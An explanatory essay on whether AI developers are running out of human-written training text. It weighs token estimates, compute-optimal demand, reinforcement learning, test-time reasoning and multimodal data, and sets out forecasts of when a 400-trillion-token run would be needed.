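The largest training sets may well be secret, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish figures for their leading models. Outside estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's database lists 4.9 trillion tokens for GPT-4, while Villalobos and colleagues calculated about 13 trillion for models with around the compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Repeated text could explain part of the difference, since the database is supposed to count only unique tokens.

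Epoch AI's database has one entry far above the trend, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. This appears to be an estimate derived from compute, since dividing the model's estimated 4.9e24 FLOP by six times its roughly 5 billion active parameters gives about the same number. Such an estimate would include every token the model processed in later training stages, most of which it probably generated itself.

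Compute is a better guide to the frontier. Parekh's figure for GPT-6 Astra, about 1e27 FLOP, implies 58 trillion tokens for a compute-optimal dense model. Training such a model on 400 trillion tokens would take about 4.8e28 FLOP, 48 times as much. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach 400 trillion tokens in the spring of 2029, about a year later than the 2024 forecast. They could reach it sooner if they overtrain.

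### Has data already run out?

In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said AI had reached "peak data". He compared data to a fossil fuel and argued that pretraining as developers know it would end, because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet. Six months earlier, Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote Epoch AI's forecast, had made a similar comparison to a gold rush that uses up a natural resource (Fortune (2024)).

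In January 2025, Elon Musk said that AI companies had exhausted essentially all human knowledge for training in 2024. Neema Raphael, the chief data officer of Goldman Sachs, said in October 2025 that these companies had already run out of data.

Taken literally, these claims are wrong. The indexed web probably has 50 to 100 trillion distinct good tokens, and the largest disclosed training set has 36 trillion, some of them probably repeated or synthetic. But the claims are close to true for a developer who relies on Common Crawl and filters it strictly. Olmo 3's web pool and FineWeb2 together contain about 13 trillion tokens. Four passes over both would provide 52 trillion, less than the 58 trillion that a compute-optimal dense run at 1e27 FLOP needs.

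In the forum discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, one participant offers a more careful version of the pessimistic view. They expect text to be "in some trouble" even with 2026 compute and in a lot of trouble by 2028 to 2030, but say scaling has not ended. They aren't sure text will run out by 2030, because most published research on training assumed unlimited data. Companies that spend several years looking for ways around a shortage may find them.

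Epoch AI has been more optimistic about data overall than about text. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, it estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, including images, video and audio. That would allow training runs of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP. Even the low end is about 60 times the training compute of GPT-6 Astra.

Epoch AI's 2025 report on AI in 2030 says that data won't run out by then, although human-generated text might. It argues that training can keep growing if either synthetic data or other media prove useful enough. The full report says that public text could plausibly run out before 2027, while its summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, says there is enough to scale until at least 2027. Google DeepMind, which has an interest in continued investment in AI, commissioned the work, though Epoch AI says the conclusions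 are its own.

Sutskever and Epoch AI therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both expect human text to stop supporting ever larger pretraining runs. They differ mainly in emphasis, since Epoch AI expects total training data to keep growing after that.

### How reinforcement learning changed the demand for text

*Reinforcement learning* lets a model learn from its own attempts. The model tries a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. For a programming task, the score can come from running the code against tests.

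This takes very little human text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 learned from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems with checkable answers and generated trillions of tokens of attempts at them, at least ten thousand for every human-written token.

Recent models go through several stages of this kind. After pretraining Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA fine-tuned it on synthetic examples and then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science and tasks with software tools. In a final stage, NVIDIA used specialised "teacher" models to guide the main model on its own attempts. DeepSeek trained separate experts for different subjects with reinforcement learning and then combined their skills in a single model. For Kimi K2, Moonshot AI generated many examples of a model acting as an agent and trained Kimi K2 in real and simulated environments (*Kimi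 K2* (2025)).

The demand model's formula, D = √(20C/6), assumes that all compute goes into pretraining, so it overestimates the text needed when some compute goes into reinforcement learning. If half of a 1e27 FLOP budget goes into reinforcement learning, the pretraining half needs only 41 trillion tokens instead of 58 trillion. This postpones the shortage by only about five months, because compute that grows fivefold a year doubles in that time.

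The table shows when a frontier run would need 400 trillion tokens, starting from 1e27 FLOP at the end of 2026. Except where noted, total compute grows fivefold a year and developers pretrain compute-optimally.

| Assumption | Total compute at that point | Date |
|---|---|---|
| All compute goes into pretraining | 4.8e28 FLOP | spring 2029 |
| Half goes into reinforcement learning | 9.6e28 FLOP | autumn 2029 |
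| Nine tenths goes into reinforcement learning | 4.8e29 FLOP | autumn 2030 |
| Developers overtrain fivefold | 9.6e27 FLOP | spring 2028 |
| Compute grows only 2.5-fold a year | 4.8e28 FLOP | early 2031 |

The last row uses the rate at which the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Training runs can grow faster than that for a while by taking a larger share of all chips. In 2025 a frontier run used only about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity while it was running.

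The dates in the table all assume that pretraining keeps growing at a steady rate. Reinforcement learning could matter much more if it gives developers a reason to stop enlarging their pretraining sets. *AI in 2030* predicted that the growth of human-written datasets might slow for this reason, which is consistent with the record dataset size not having risen since April 2025.

### More reasoning for each question

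Developers can also improve a model's answers without more training by letting it write out more reasoning first. DeepSeek tested V4-Pro without reasoning and with the maximum amount. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | No reasoning | Maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| HMMT, a school mathematics competition | 31.7 | 95.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard expert questions | 7.7 | 37.7 |
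| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 72.9 | 90.1 |
| SimpleQA-Verified, short factual questions | 45.0 | 57.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 82.9 | 87.5 |

Reasoning tripled the mathematics score but raised the score on factual questions by less than a third. A model can work out a proof step by step, but it can't deduce a fact like someone's date of birth, which has to come from training text or from a search while the model is answering. Epoch AI notes that if models become good at using search, developers will have less need to collect text that is already searchable.

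Long answers also produce a lot of text that developers could train on. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion words a day, according to Villalobos and colleagues. That is 36.5 trillion words a year, or about 46 trillion tokens, more than Qwen3's training set. But very little of this text is independently checked, so only a small part could add new information.

### Images and video

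Many developers now train their models on images, video and audio as well as text. How much this adds to the supply depends on how images are converted into tokens. Villalobos and colleagues count an image, or a second of video, as about 30 tokens. In a 2022 paper, they estimated that there were between 8 and 23 trillion images online. At that rate, the images amount to 240 to 690 trillion tokens, about the same as the raw text on the indexed web.

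In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI judged that there were too few images and videos to prevent a data shortage. Later that year, it thought media other than text could triple the available data, and in 2025 it raised this to ten times or more, depending on how the media are converted into tokens. Dividing each image into 300 tokens instead of 30 makes the supply of image tokens ten times as large without adding any images, so these multipliers are a poor guide to how much a model would learn.

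Even taken at face value, they would delay a shortage only for a limited time. If demand for data grows 2.4-fold a year, tripling the supply delays a shortage by 15 months, and a tenfold increase delays it by 2.6 years.

The best evidence that images help comes from *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), in which Moonshot AI found that training on text and images together improved the model's performance on both. Including a small share of images from early in training worked better than adding them late. Because the best share was small, this doesn't show that images can replace large amounts of text. Epoch AI also noted in 2025 that models were still weaker at understanding images than at understanding text.

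### Do better models refute the data limit?

Models have kept improving while disclosed training sets have stopped growing. In Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* (2025), a combined index of many benchmarks rose by about 15.5 points a year from the start of 2024, faster than before. Developers continued to release stronger models throughout 2026, although none in the table above trained on more text than Qwen3.

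This is good evidence against the claim that progress depends on ever more human text. It is much weaker evidence about the limit of 300 to 400 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues forecast. No developer is known to have come close to that limit, so the models of 2025 and 2026 haven't tested it. They would be a stronger test if closed developers published their token counts.

Pretraining still improves models. Epoch AI cites GPT-4.5, which scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA and 26% higher on hard mathematics questions. Tenfold increases in compute had typically raised those scores by 14% and 19%.

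DeepSeek's results suggest that larger models also get more out of the same text. The company pretrained both V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, and V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, on more than 32 trillion tokens. Before any later training, Flash answered 30.1% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly and Pro answered 55.2%. V3.2, an older model with 671 billion parameters, answered 28.3% correctly, although its original training set was less than half the size of theirs. On this test, making the model larger helped far more than doubling the text did.

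Better training methods would let developers keep building better models from the same stock of text after new text runs out. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year. Under the compute-optimal rule, the text needed would then fall about 1.6-fold a year. These gains don't postpone the date when text runs out if developers keep spending as much compute as they can.

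The main doubt is whether reinforcement learning can sustain progress on its own. Epoch AI cites early evidence from Yue and colleagues (2025) that it may mostly draw out abilities a model already has from pretraining. If that holds for today's larger training runs, a shortage of text would eventually slow reinforcement learning as well. Rapid gains in mathematics and programming suggest that reinforcement learning can improve models a great deal where software can check the answers, but there is less reason to be confident about other fields.

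Spending suggests that developers still find compute scarcer than data. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone, more than the roughly $7 billion that DePue thinks the whole industry pays outside suppliers for data in a year. Villalobos and colleagues expected spending on data to overtake spending on compute if data became the bottleneck, and so far it hasn't.
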